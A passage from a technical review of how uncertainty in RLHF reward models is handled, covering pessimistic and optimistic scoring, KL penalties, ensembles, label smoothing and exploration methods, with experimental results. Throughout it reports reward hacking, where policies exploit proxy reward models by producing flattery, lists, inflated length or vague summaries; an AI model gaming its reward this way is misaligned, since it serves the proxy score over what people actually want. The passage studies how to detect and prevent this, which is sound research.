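| Optimistic | 1 | 0 |

If both tastes are equally likely, the greedy policy loses 0.27 on average and the other two lose 0.5. So the case for pessimism depends on believing that poorly covered responses are mostly bad. That belief works like a low prior average in shrinkage, although it doesn't appear in the pessimistic formula.

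Two papers give reasons for that belief. Buckman and colleagues argue that most real tasks have an enormous number of bad policies, many mediocre ones and a few good ones, and that the data contain little information about most of them. A naive method will then overrate some of these policies and choose one, which will probably be bad. Xiao and colleagues give a counting argument. Suppose that chance decides which options get many ratings and that the rest get one each. With ten options, five of them with many ratings, the lower bound has a better guarantee than the upper bound in at least 251 of the 252 possible cases. The upper bound has a better guarantee only if all the options with many ratings are worse than all the others. In their simulations, too, the lower bound won more often as the number of options grew.

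The responses people rate aren't a random sample, though, because they usually come from the current policy or an earlier one. If that policy is weak, the responses with many ratings may be mostly bad and the good ones unrated. Pessimism does worst in this case.

Xiao and colleagues prove that no rule can do well in every case. For any rule, there are problems on which its loss is larger than that of another minimax-optimal rule by an arbitrarily large factor. To single out pessimism, they had to change the criterion. They divide a rule's loss by the difficulty of estimating the best option's value for someone who already knows which option is best. By this measure the lower bound is nearly optimal, while optimistic and greedy rules can be arbitrarily bad. When raters dislike flattery, the value of the best response is easy to estimate, so the greedy policy's loss of 0.27 counts heavily.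 When they like it, the best value is hard to estimate, so the pessimistic policy's loss of 1 counts for little. The criterion therefore favours pessimism by construction wherever coverage is poor. Xiao and colleagues present it as a description of what pessimism is good at, and it doesn't settle whether a developer should weigh losses this way.

### What a KL penalty changes

The policies so far always give the response with the best score. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, prove that once training includes a KL penalty, plain estimates are enough and developers don't need to compute confidence widths. To get within ε of the best penalised policy, a developer needs a number of comparisons proportional to 1/ε, the same order that earlier work achieved with pessimism.

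The penalty limits the damage from an overestimate. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a penalty of strength τ, the best policy can't make any response more than e^(1/τ) times as likely as it was under the reference model, even a rare response with an inflated score.

When the penalty is weak, the limit is too high to help, because the number of comparisons in the theorem includes a factor of e^(2/τ). That factor is about 7 when τ is 1 and about 485 million when τ is 0.1. The data must also cover the responses that the reference model gives, so the theorem gives no bound for the flattery example if those include response 4, which nobody compared. Wu and colleagues' result is reassuring about gentle optimisation, but reward hacking is already a smaller problem there.

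Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, gets an even faster rate by asking only whether the reward model ranks the right response first. The expected loss then falls exponentially with the number of comparisons. The proof requires that the best response lead all others by a clear margin and that the comparisons be drawn at random from the reference policy. The random draws make a large difference. If 1% of all comparisons concerned flattery, 10,000 comparisons would include about 100 of them, and the chance that half or more went the wrong way would be less than one in 100,000. The chance does not shrink like this in Zhu and colleagues' example, because flattery's share of the comparisons falls as n grows.

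Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) say in *Iterative Data Smoothing* that such an example imitates a problem with about as many dimensions as comparisons and uneven coverage. That is probably the more realistic assumption for language, since responses can differ in more ways than any set of ratings will cover. Kang's result is more relevant to common features, which raters see repeatedly.

### Smoothing labels instead of computing widths

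The same 2024 paper explains why developers can't simply apply the pessimistic method to a neural network. Estimating a confidence interval for such a model is hard and takes a lot of computation, and the method's guarantee requires bounded rewards. Without bounds, a response that wins its only comparison has no finite best-fitting score, so subtracting a finite interval width makes no difference.

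Zhu and colleagues propose changing the labels instead. Each comparison starts with a label of 1 or 0, depending on which response won. After every pass through the data, the algorithm moves each label partway toward the reward model's current predicted probability. When raters have compared a pair hundreds of times, the model learns the result before the labels move much, but when they have compared it only once, the label drifts toward 0.5 before the model learns much from it. The scores of rarely compared responses therefore stay close to their starting values.

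The method was inspired by pessimism, but its effect is closer to shrinkage. A rarely compared response keeps roughly its initial score, which can be higher than the score of a response that raters have often rejected. A lower bound would usually give the rarely compared response a lower score.

The paper also helps explain why developers often train a reward model for just one pass. If all scores start out equal, a single training step on the whole data set ranks responses by wins minus losses. Miller rejected this rule for websites because it favours items with many ratings. In a reward model, the same bias gives some protection against overrating responses that were lucky in a few comparisons.

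In a simulation with 60 comparisons and 10 or 20 options, smoothing led to the best option, while both plain and pessimistic maximum likelihood over-optimised. The authors ran the simulation with only one random seed and suspect that unbounded rewards caused the pessimistic method's failure. They also trained reward models of 125 million to 3 billion parameters on labels from a 6-billion-parameter gold model. With ordinary reward-model training, the gold reward began to fall within a few thousand steps of policy training, but with smoothing it kept rising. Smoothing deals with noise in scarce labels, but the authors accept that bias may also contribute to over-optimisation.

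### One formula for means, minimums and variance penalties

Developers who use an ensemble of reward models have to combine several scores into one. They may take the average, take the minimum, or subtract a multiple of the variance. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derives all three methods from a single formula.

Suppose that a probability distribution p describes what is known about a response's reward r. An imaginary adversary can replace p with any other distribution Q to make the reward look worse, but pays β for each unit of KL divergence between Q and p. The response's effective reward is the lowest total that the adversary can reach:

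minimum over Q of [average of r under Q + β × KL(Q, p)]

This is the KL-penalised training problem turned upside down, and its solution has the same form. The adversary multiplies the probability of each value r by e^(−r/β) and then divides by Z, the average of e^(−r/β) under p, so that everything sums to one. The logarithm of new probability over old is −r/β − log Z. Averaging this under Q and multiplying by β gives the adversary's cost, which is minus the average of r under Q, minus β log Z. The two averages of r cancel, and what remains is

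effective reward = −β log E[e^(−r/β)]

with E for the average under p. If p is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the average of e^(−r/β) is e^(−μ/β + σ²/2β²), so the effective reward is μ − σ²/2β. This is the variance penalty, with its size now fixed by β. When β is very large, the adversary can't afford to change anything, and the formula gives the mean. When β is close to zero, changes are almost free, and the adversary puts all the probability on the lowest value.

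Changing both minus signs to plus gives an optimistic rule, which Hahami and colleagues derive without an adversary. A KL-penalised policy multiplies the old probability of a response by e^(r/β) if its reward r is known. If r is uncertain, the policy can use the average of this multiplier, which amounts to giving the response a reward of β log E[e^(r/β)]. For a normal distribution that is μ + σ²/(2β), so uncertainty raises the score. Neither sign follows from the mathematics alone, so a developer has to decide on other grounds whether to prepare for an adversary.

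To see how the rules differ, suppose that eight models in an ensemble of ten score a response 4 and the other two score it 0. The mean is then 3.2 and the variance is 2.56.

| Rule | β = 10 | β = 1 | β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact pessimistic formula | 3.06 | 1.54 | 0.32 |
| Mean minus variance/2β | 3.07 | 1.92 | −3.20 |
| Exact optimistic formula | 3.32 | 3.78 | 3.96 |

The variance penalty is a good approximation when β is large. When β is small, it can give a score of −3.20, even though no model in the ensemble scored the response below zero. The penalty is also the same whether the outlying scores are low or high. If eight models gave 0 and two gave 4, the variance would not change, and with a β of 1 the penalty would again be 1.28. The exact formula deducts 1.66 when two models score far below the rest and only 0.58 when two score far above, which seems more sensible.

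Hahami and colleagues use the same β for the adversary and the policy's KL penalty, so a policy with more freedom to move is also more cautious about uncertainty. They acknowledge that this is a simplification and that the two values can differ. Small ensembles are a bigger practical problem, because with five models the typical error in the estimated variance is about 71% of its true value. The derivation also takes p as given, so it can't show whether the models' disagreement reliably predicts their errors.

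### Errors that every model shares

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves how far averaging reward models can reduce those errors. It treats each reward model as a random draw from all the models that a training process might produce, so the average of n models approaches the process's expected reward model as n grows. The true reward of the policy trained on this average approaches that of the policy the expected model would produce, and the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. A large enough ensemble therefore leads to the ideal policy if the expected model is correct, but averaging does not remove any bias in the expected model.

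For example, suppose each model's score for a long answer includes a shared error of +1 point and an independent error with a standard deviation of one point. Averaging four models cuts the standard deviation of the independent error to half a point, and averaging 100 cuts it to a tenth, but the shared error stays at one point. The policy then magnifies the shared error, because with a τ of 0.1, one extra point of reward multiplies a response's probability relative to the others by about 22,000.

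The theorem covers only averaging, but pessimistic rules don't remove an error that all the models share either. Adding one point to every model's score raises the minimum by one point, leaves the variance unchanged, and raises Hahami and colleagues' effective reward by one point for any β. This fits the "herding" found in experiments with ensembles.

When ratings are scarce, one unlucky rating can cause an error that several models share. If a developer trains ten models on the same comparisons and changes only the random seed, all ten are trained on the one comparison in which a rater preferred flattery, and all ten may learn to reward it. Training each model on its own random resample of the comparisons would help somewhat, because about 37% of the resamples would leave that comparison out and the models might disagree about flattery. But resampling can't correct a bias that is present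 throughout the data.

### One true reward

Nearly all these proofs assume that a single true reward exists. Zhu and colleagues represent it with one set of weights θ that all raters share. Monteiro Paes and colleagues define the gold reward as one that perfectly measures the preferences of "a user". Under this assumption, different choices by different people count as noise around that reward.

When people's preferences differ, more ratings can make a developer more confident in the wrong answer. Suppose 60% of people prefer response A to B by two points, 40% prefer B to A by four points, and each person chooses as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. A random rater then picks A about 54% of the time, so a reward model with enough data puts A ahead by 0.14. But the average of people's rewards puts B ahead by 0.4, if it makes sense to average them at all. With more ratings, the confidence set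 tightens around 0.14. Pessimism doesn't help, because the estimate accurately reflects how often raters pick A, not the average of their rewards.

The proofs also assume that comparisons are independent, which is doubtful when 36 of them come from one labeller's ranking. They don't account for who gave each rating, so ten ratings from one person count the same as one rating from each of ten people.

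Xiao and colleagues' results are less sensitive to disagreement. If each rating comes from a randomly chosen person and the aim is the highest average rating, the theorems still hold, because differences between people only add variance. Wu and colleagues also prove a version of their theorem that doesn't need a reward. It uses only the probability that a rater prefers one response to another, and the goal is a policy that does at least as well as any other in a direct comparison, after allowing for the KL penalty. These probabilities can represent a divided population, but a 40% minority still loses every direct comparison.

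Hahami and colleagues' formula would work just as well with a distribution over people as with one over guesses. The ten scores in the ensemble example could come from eight people who like a response and two who don't. Asking more people would then change neither the split nor the deduction. With a β of 0.2, the response would still score only 0.32, so the two who dislike it would nearly have a veto.

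## Experiments on reward hacking with a fixed set of ratings

No theorem guarantees that substitutes for exact confidence widths, such as disagreement within an ensemble, are large where a neural reward model is wrong, but experiments can test whether they are. Researchers train a reward model on a fixed set of ratings, optimise one policy against its plain scores and another against pessimistic scores, and compare the two policies' responses.

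### A large model in place of the raters

Many researchers copy Gao and colleagues' design, in which a large "gold" reward model rates responses in place of people. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) used it for the first study of ensembles as a defence against reward hacking in language models. A policy with 1.4 billion parameters wrote two responses to each of 46,000 prompts. A gold model with 7 billion parameters, trained on human preferences, scored both and marked the higher-scoring one as preferred. The team trained smaller proxy reward models, most with 44 million parameters, on these labels. They then optimised the policy against the proxies and used the gold model to score the results.

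The gold model, which produced the labels, can score any response at any stage of training on the same scale. If the gold score falls while the proxy score rises, the cause must be reward hacking, because the gold model hasn't changed.

Gao and colleagues had used labels without errors. Coste and colleagues also made a noisy version of their data by flipping 25% of the labels at random, because human annotators typically agree only 60–75% of the time. Two raters who each err independently 25% of the time agree on 62.5% of pairs, which is near the low end of the human range and close to the 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers. The flips are less realistic in that they affect obvious pairs as often as close ones.

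### Averages, minimums and penalties

Coste and colleagues trained ensembles of five proxies on the same labels. The proxies differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting values of the last layer and the order of the training data. They combined the five scores by taking the mean, taking the minimum, or subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean. They then ran best-of-n with up to 12,500 responses per prompt, which corresponds to a KL distance of about 8.4.

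Without label noise, all three methods raised the final gold score by up to about 30% over the average for a single proxy, and none over-optimised. With noise, the gain was up to about 75%. The mean over-optimised in this case, and its gold score peaked and then fell, but the minimum and the variance penalty still showed no decline.

A gain of 75% is hard to interpret because Bradley–Terry rewards have no natural zero, so the percentage depends on where the scale starts. Win rates are clearer. With noisy labels and n at 12,500, the response chosen by an ensemble had a higher gold score than the one chosen by a single proxy on 57.8% of prompts for the mean, 58.3% for the minimum and 58.2% for the variance penalty. With proxies of 1.3 billion parameters, the win rate was 72% for the mean and 74% for the penalty. By this measure, most of the benefit in best-of-n came from using five models instead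 of one, and pessimism added little.

Pessimism made more difference in reinforcement learning. With the smallest proxies, of 7 million parameters, policies trained on the mean beat those trained on a single proxy on 51% of prompts, while policies trained with the variance penalty did so on 59%. With the largest proxies, the figures were 56% and 63%. The standard deviations are mostly around three points, so these differences are not very precise.

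Disagreement within the ensemble helps explain the gap. When the team trained a policy on the mean score with noisy labels, the variance between the five proxies grew about 2.5 times during training. With a variance penalty, it grew by only about 20%. The policy trained on the mean apparently moved toward responses that one or two proxies overrated, which is enough to raise the mean.

In reinforcement learning, the two pessimistic methods, the minimum and the variance penalty, reduced over-optimisation but did not stop it on their own. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 prevented it without noticeably reducing performance. With noisy labels and a single proxy, preventing over-optimisation required a KL penalty of 0.2, and the final gold score was much lower. The mean did best with a KL penalty of 0.1. Wu and colleagues proved that plain estimates can be enough under a KL penalty, but in these experiments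 a penalty strong enough to prevent over-optimisation of a plain estimate also prevented much of the improvement.

The benefits of the ensembles persisted with 35% noise, with more training data and with training runs more than three times as long. Four proxies did about as well as five. In one of the responses that Coste and colleagues print, a policy trained on a single proxy was asked for the airport closest to Seattle and repeated several times that the airport was a major hub for a variety of airlines. The policy trained with a variance penalty didn't repeat itself in this way, but its answer was still wrong. It placed the airport about 70 miles east of the city, when it is about 14 miles south.

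### Separately pretrained reward models

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less optimistic conclusion using human preference data. They worked with summaries of Reddit posts and with conversations between people and an assistant, and added a third task in which summaries had to be factually consistent with an article. To see where reward models' errors come from, they pretrained a language model from scratch five times at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters. They then fine-tuned each one five times on each task's data, producing 25 reward models per task and size.

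The 25 models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. For the largest summary models, the average accuracy was 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But the models disagreed about responses selected by optimisation. When one model was used to select the best of 64 summaries, it scored the selected summaries at 2.88 on average. Models from the same pretraining run scored them at 2.63, and models from other runs at 2.35. A summary drawn at random scored 0.67. So reward models that share their pretraining also share some of their errors, and they overrate responses selected using one another.

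Test accuracy therefore can't show which reward model is safe to optimise. Coste and colleagues also found that, of the five proxies they trained without noise, the one with the worst validation loss was not over-optimised, while others with better losses were.

Eisenstein and colleagues built ensembles of five reward models that either shared one pretraining run or were each pretrained separately. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which a larger reward model preferred the chosen response to one from the starting policy.

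| Method | Summaries, best of 64 | Conversations, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Shared pretraining, minimum | 86.8% | 78.8% |
| Shared pretraining, mean | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Separate pretraining, minimum | 88.3% | 79.2% |
| Separate pretraining, mean | 90.0% | 81.6% |

Ensembles did better when their reward models were pretrained separately, and taking the minimum of the models' scores did worse than taking the mean in every comparison. On conversations, the minimum of five separately pretrained models did worse even than the mean of five that shared their pretraining. The more conservative methods did slightly better only with smaller reward models on the summaries.

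Taking the minimum also requires the models' scores to be comparable. Bradley–Terry training doesn't fix the overall level of the scores, so one model may score every response to a prompt three points lower than the others do. The minimum would then be that model's score, regardless of the other four. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this by adding a small term to the training loss that pushes the two scores in each pair to sum to zero.

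Part of the difference between the two studies may come from different amounts of optimisation. Best-of-64 has a KL distance of about 3.2, far below the 8.4 in Coste and colleagues' experiment. An average is more likely to fail when the search is long enough to find responses that one model badly overrates.

But reinforcement learning moves the policy much further, and a penalty for disagreement did not clearly beat the mean there either. For conversations, the next table shows the results of using the smallest reward models (220 million parameters), as judged by the larger one. A lower KL penalty lets the policy optimise harder.

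| KL penalty | Single model | Shared pretraining, mean | Separate pretraining, mean | Separate pretraining, mean minus standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 | 1.34 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 | 1.70 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 | 0.64 |

With a weak KL penalty, all four methods over-optimised. Separate pretraining protected the policy better than subtracting the standard deviation did. It also takes more compute, because a developer has to pretrain several language models instead of fine-tuning one several times.

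Even these results may be too favourable, because the larger reward model was trained on the same preference data as the models it was used to evaluate. When Eisenstein and colleagues used PaLM 2, a general language model, to compare responses instead, they found more reward hacking. Ensembles still did better than single reward models.

### Errors that five models agree on

Eisenstein and colleagues also looked for changes in the responses that no ensemble prevented. In the conversation data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses were lists. After training against an ensemble of separately pretrained models, about half of the policy's responses were lists. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, as did the passages they copied from the posts. Raters had slightly preferred longer summaries, but training lengthened them far beyond anything in the data. In the factual task,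 summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers, presumably because a vague summary is less likely to contradict its source.

All five members of the ensemble rewarded these changes, so taking the minimum score would not have prevented them. These are shared errors of the kind that Monteiro Paes and colleagues' theorem describes. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the models' disagreement is a good guide to uncertainty near the boundary between preferred and rejected responses. Far from the training data, where optimisation takes the policy, that disagreement can be much too small because all the models extrapolate in the same way.

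Coste and colleagues' design was less likely to reveal such errors. Their gold model was also a language model trained on preferences, so it may have shared some of the proxies' bias toward lists or length. In that case, responses that exploited the bias would raise both scores.

### Training a reward model to distrust its favourites

Pessimism doesn't require several models. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, start with an ordinary reward model and fine-tune it against its own choices, a method they call PET. At each step they draw 64 responses to a prompt, find the one that the reward model scores highest, and adjust the model to reduce

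(score of the top response − score of a reference response) + β × (error in predicting the raters' choices)

The first part lowers the score of whichever response best-of-n would choose, and the second part keeps that score from falling where the ratings support it. If raters have often preferred responses like the top one, lowering its score would make the model's predictions worse, so the score stays high. If the high score is only an extrapolation, the model can lower it with little loss of accuracy. This is the worst-case method from offline bandit theory, with a penalty on prediction error in place of an explicit list of plausible reward functions.

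Xu and colleagues tested PET on Reddit summaries with policies and reward models of about 1 billion parameters. A language model with 32 billion parameters compared the results with summaries written by people. With best-of-64, the policy's summaries won 32.0% of the comparisons under the ordinary reward model and 39.2% after PET. The results in reinforcement learning depended on the KL penalty:

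| Reward model | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 7.2% |
| Pessimistic (PET) | 36.0% | 40.8% |

Without a KL penalty, the policy collapsed when trained with the ordinary reward model but not when trained with PET. The PET policy ended at a KL distance of 114 from the reference, compared with about 9 for the ordinary model with a penalty. A large distance is therefore not harmful in itself, which supports the objection that a KL penalty doesn't depend on how well the ratings support a response. But the best result with PET was only 0.6 points better than the usual combination of an ordinary reward model and a KL penalty. In direct comparisons, PET's policy beat the six alternatives, including the untuned starting policy, between 50.1% and 72.0% of the time.

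In a second test, the policy had to continue film reviews in a positive tone. The model that labelled the training data also judged the continuations, as in the gold-model design. PET scored 98.3%, against 91.8% for ordinary reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Tone is easy for a reward model to learn, so this result is weaker evidence about reward hacking on more complicated tasks.

Three of the alternatives in these tests use direct preference optimisation (DPO) or a variant of it. DPO trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Rearranging the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty gives each response an implied reward of τ × log(new probability / old probability), plus a constant for each prompt. DPO adjusts the policy until these implied rewards predict the raters' choices.

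Researchers have made DPO more pessimistic by adding a worst-case search over reward functions (RPO) or by replacing the KL penalty with a stricter one (χPO). Despite their theoretical guarantees, neither variant clearly beat plain DPO in Xu and colleagues' tests. On summaries, plain DPO scored 38.8%, RPO 34.0% and χPO 39.2%. On film reviews, plain DPO beat both by at least 1.5 points.

Another approach is to penalise uncertainty directly during DPO. *RewardUQ* (2026), an ETH Zurich comparison of uncertainty estimates, lists a method by Houliston and colleagues that estimates uncertainty with an ensemble of small add-on networks. When DPO uses a fixed data set, it trains only on responses that raters have already compared. A penalty on uncertain pairs can then weaken the effect of a doubtful label, much like Zhu and colleagues' label smoothing, but the penalty doesn't apply to the new kinds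 of responses that a policy may start to produce.

### Estimating uncertainty inside one model

Some reward models output their own uncertainty. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) introduces PURM, a reward model that gives each response a normal distribution instead of a single score. It learns the mean and spread from ordinary comparisons by maximum likelihood. A response's uncertainty is the average overlap between its distribution and those of up to 10,000 earlier responses. Training subtracts a multiple of this uncertainty from the mean.

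To test PURM, Sun and colleagues split four public preference data sets in half. They trained one reward model on the first half and used it to train a policy with 3 billion parameters. They trained a second reward model on the other half and treated its scores as the true reward. According to the April 2025 version of the paper, the true reward began to fall after about 1,500 steps with an ordinary reward model. An ensemble of five did slightly better, and with PURM the decline began only after about 3,000 steps. However, Eisenstein and colleagues found that two reward models built on the same pretrained model tend to overrate the same responses. If Sun and colleagues used the same pretrained model for both halves, hacking may have begun before the second reward model's scores fell.

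The overlap measure gives only a small penalty to a response that scores far above all the others, although an extreme score is a common sign of reward hacking. For example, if two distributions each have a standard deviation of one, their overlap is 0.88 when their means are one point apart, but only 0.14 when they are four points apart. The comparison with recent responses limits this problem, since the policy's other responses soon reach similar scores.

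PURM's uncertainty rises when labels conflict, as well as when responses are unfamiliar. It rose by 48–110% on unfamiliar material such as legal questions and Japanese text. When Sun and colleagues reversed a growing share of the training labels, it rose until about half were reversed and then fell, although the number of labels stayed the same. A penalty based on this uncertainty can steer a policy away from responses that people disagree about, even if thousands of people have rated them.

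*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) introduces "caution", a method that lowers the reward for unusual responses. It trains a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical responses from the policy. The network makes larger errors on unusual responses, and the method subtracts a multiple of this error from the reward. Researchers in reinforcement learning have long added the same kind of error to the reward to encourage exploration.

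The experiments used best-of-n with a 3-billion-parameter policy, and the measure of quality was whether the final answer was correct. The small network was trained only on school mathematics problems (GSM8K). The table shows accuracy at the best value of n and, after the slash, at n = 512.

| Selection by | School mathematics | Harder mathematics | Mixed reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 / 71.5 | 11.5 / 8.5 | 17.3 / 1.7 |
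| Reward model with caution | 82.6 / 81.1 | 12.3 / 10.1 | 18.5 / 11.0 |
| Caution alone | 81.3 / 80.3 | 13.6 / 11.9 | 22.9 / 22.1 |

Caution greatly reduced the decline. But on the two unfamiliar sets of problems, it worked best when Yu and colleagues ignored the reward model and chose the least unusual response. This is as much evidence that the reward model was weak as that pessimism is valuable. It is also uncertain whether the method would suit tasks without a single right answer, such as writing a story, because an exceptionally good story is probably unusual, while the correct solution to a mathematics problem needn't be.

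*RewardUQ* compares four ways of estimating uncertainty but doesn't train a policy. Two are ensembles, one of small networks on top of a shared language model and one of lightweight adapters throughout it. The third randomly switches off parts of a DPO-trained model and measures how much the implied reward varies. The fourth is a Bayesian version of a linear reward model, with nearly the same width as Zhu and colleagues' but no reference point. The comparison uses three training sets of 62,000 to 273,000 pairs and language models of up to 32 billion parameters. The main score rises with confident correct predictions and falls with confident wrong ones. A prediction is confident if the two responses' intervals don't overlap.

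The Bayesian linear model did best in most settings, but the ensemble of small networks beat it on one of the training sets. The starting model mattered more than the method. Both methods did much better when they started from a language model already trained as a reward model. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) also found that ensembles and other existing methods gave inconsistent results across three data sets, although its own method did best on all three.

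*RewardUQ* uses a fixed collection of comparisons for its tests and leaves out policy training, to separate the quality of the estimates from the other things that affect reinforcement learning. Eisenstein and colleagues' 25 models were nearly equal on that kind of test and then diverged under optimisation, so a good result there doesn't guarantee protection against reward hacking.

### One label, however many people stand behind it

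Suppose one person prefers response A to B, and five people all prefer C to D. If each rater has a 25% chance of error, as in Coste and colleagues' simulation, and neither response is favoured in advance, the first label has a 75% chance of being right and the second a 99.6% chance. A data set that keeps only the winner and loser of each pair doesn't show this difference, so five reward models trained on it with different random seeds can't take it into account. The models may disagree more about A than about C, but only because A is unusual or its label conflicts with others.

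The Bayesian linear model's uncertainty interval narrows with every comparison in the data, so the model could account for the number of raters if the data set listed all five choices separately. UltraFeedback, one of the training sets in *RewardUQ*, has no human raters to count because an AI system labeled it.

Coste and colleagues varied the number of prompts and the amount of noise, but gave each pair only one label. Their results at different noise levels still give a rough idea of the effect of adding raters. With a 25% error rate, a majority of three raters is wrong about 16% of the time and a majority of five about 10%. The ensembles' advantage in best-of-n fell from about 75% to about 30% without noise, so pessimism would probably help less if each pair had more raters. A more direct test would give some pairs one rater and others five, and check whether the estimated uncertainty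 is lower for the pairs with five.

Both the calculation and the gold-model design treat every minority vote as an error. In the gold-model design, the flipped labels are wrong by definition, so a method gets a higher gold score by ignoring them. If a quarter of raters consistently preferred short answers and the rest preferred long ones, a method that ignored the quarter would also score well, provided the gold model represented the majority. The gold score therefore can't distinguish a method that is robust to careless raters from one that ignores people with different tastes.

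Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, do allow raters to differ. In their model, the chance that a rater prefers A to B is

1 / (1 + e^(−s(r(A) − r(B))))

where s depends on characteristics of the rater, such as age or education, and measures how reliably people like them pick the better response. If A is one point better, a rater with an s of 2 picks it 88% of the time and a rater with an s of 0.5 picks it 62% of the time. The method estimates the rewards and the values of s together, calculates a confidence interval for each response's reward, and chooses the response with the highest lower bound. Liu and colleagues prove that the expected loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n comparisons, and report that the lower bound can improve on ordinary best-of-n with real language-model data.

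All raters in this model still share one true reward r and differ only in how well they recognise it. A group with the opposite taste would get a negative s. A rater with an s of −1 picks the better response only 27% of the time, so the method counts each of that rater's votes as evidence for the response they rejected. This makes sense for raters who misread the instructions, but the votes of a group that sincerely prefers short answers would help make the policy's answers longer.

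## Experiments in which the learner chooses what people rate next

With a fixed set of ratings, a developer can only decide how far to trust each score. If people are still rating responses, the scores can also determine which responses they see next. If the scores are cautious, a response that scores low because few people have rated it may never get the ratings that would raise its score.

### How a good response gets stuck

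Suppose 80% of people would approve of one response and 60% of another, and three people have rated each. By bad luck, only one of the three approved of the better response, while two approved of the worse one. The developer now shows each new rater whichever response has the higher Wilson lower bound. That is the worse response, with a bound of 0.21 against 0.06. Its bound will climb towards 0.60 as ratings come in, while the better response stays at 0.06 because nobody new rates it. The worse response's bound would fall below the better one's if the next seven raters all rejected it, but the chance of that is under 0.2%.

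Bad starts are fairly common. With three ratings each, the ordinary response gets more approvals than the better one about 15% of the time. Shrinkage can lead to the same trap, as the table shows.

| Rule | Better response (1 of 3) | Ordinary response (2 of 3) | Ordinary response later (60 of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson lower bound | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| Posterior mean, Beta(6, 4) | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
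| Wilson upper bound | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.69 |

The learner returns to the better response only if it chooses by upper bound. It still picks the ordinary response first, but that response's upper bound falls as its ratings accumulate. After 12 approvals in 20 ratings, the bound has dropped to 0.78, low enough that the next rater sees the better response.

*Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) models customers who arrive one at a time, read all earlier reviews of two products, buy one and review it. The paper proves that if everyone buys the product with the higher average rating, there is a real chance that nobody ever buys the better product again. When the products are close in quality, the proven minimum for this chance shrinks only as 1/√N, where N is the number of initial reviews of each product, so quadrupling the initial reviews halves it. Customers who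 choose by a lower bound on each product's quality do no better, however mild or strong their pessimism.

A fixed upper bound can also fail. If all three raters had rejected the better response, its Wilson upper bound would be 0.56, and the ordinary response's bound would usually stay above that permanently. The standard remedy, the UCB1 algorithm, uses a wider interval when more choices lie ahead. Banihashem and colleagues write the upper bound as the average plus √(η/n), where η grows with the logarithm of the total number of choices. If η is the logarithm of 10,000, or 9.2, a response with no approvals keeps a bound above 0.60 until 26 people have rejected it. Losing a good response by accident is therefore very unlikely, but many people have to look at bad ones.

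Thompson sampling uses a random draw instead of a bound. The learner draws one reward function, with each weighted by how probable it is, and acts as if it were true. With two separate responses, the learner draws an approval rate for each and shows the one with the higher draw. If all approval rates were equally likely beforehand, the better response gets the higher draw about 24% of the time after its unlucky start. It still does so about 19% of the time after 60 of 100 raters have approved of the ordinary response, so it is usually shown again soon. If all three raters had rejected it, it would still be shown about 3% of the time.

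In these examples, a rating of one response gives no information about the other. A reward model pools information between similar responses, so the trap applies more to unfamiliar kinds of response than to single responses. Banihashem and colleagues also point to earlier proofs that always choosing the option that looks best can work well when circumstances vary enough from one choice to the next. Varied prompts may likewise provide some of the exploration, so experiments are needed to find out whether deliberate exploration adds much for language models.

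### Thompson sampling with a fixed policy

In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) kept the policy fixed and varied how the learner chose pairs of responses for rating. Gemini Nano, a small Google model, wrote 100 candidate responses to each prompt. A reward model built on the much larger Gemini Pro stood in for the raters, picking the winner of each pair at random with Bradley–Terry probabilities. The learner updated its own reward model after every 32 choices.

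To track uncertainty, the learner used ten small networks on top of Gemini Nano's internal features. Training pulled each network towards its own random starting values, so the networks continued to disagree where choices were scarce. The team compared four ways of picking a pair:

- random selection, the usual practice, which takes two responses as the policy writes them;
- score-only selection, which favours responses with high predicted rewards and ignores uncertainty;
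- "infomax", which takes the pair whose predicted result varies most between networks;
- double Thompson sampling, which picks one of the ten networks at random and takes its favourite response, then does the same again until it has a different second response.

Double Thompson sampling did best. With about a tenth as many choices, it matched the quality that random selection reached with 30,000. Quality here means how often the simulated rater preferred the learner's best-of-100 response to an ordinary one. Infomax started well and then fell far behind. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that it uses ratings on any uncertain response, including ones that earlier choices have shown to be poor.

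They also followed a single prompt to show how score-only selection can get stuck. The simulated rater preferred one response to another 57.5% of the time. Both learners at some point predicted the opposite. Under double Thompson sampling, the interval around the prediction still included the right answer, and further choices corrected the error. Score-only selection still had the order wrong after 40,000 choices. The team selected this prompt as an illustration, but score-only selection got stuck in the same way as in the example with two responses.

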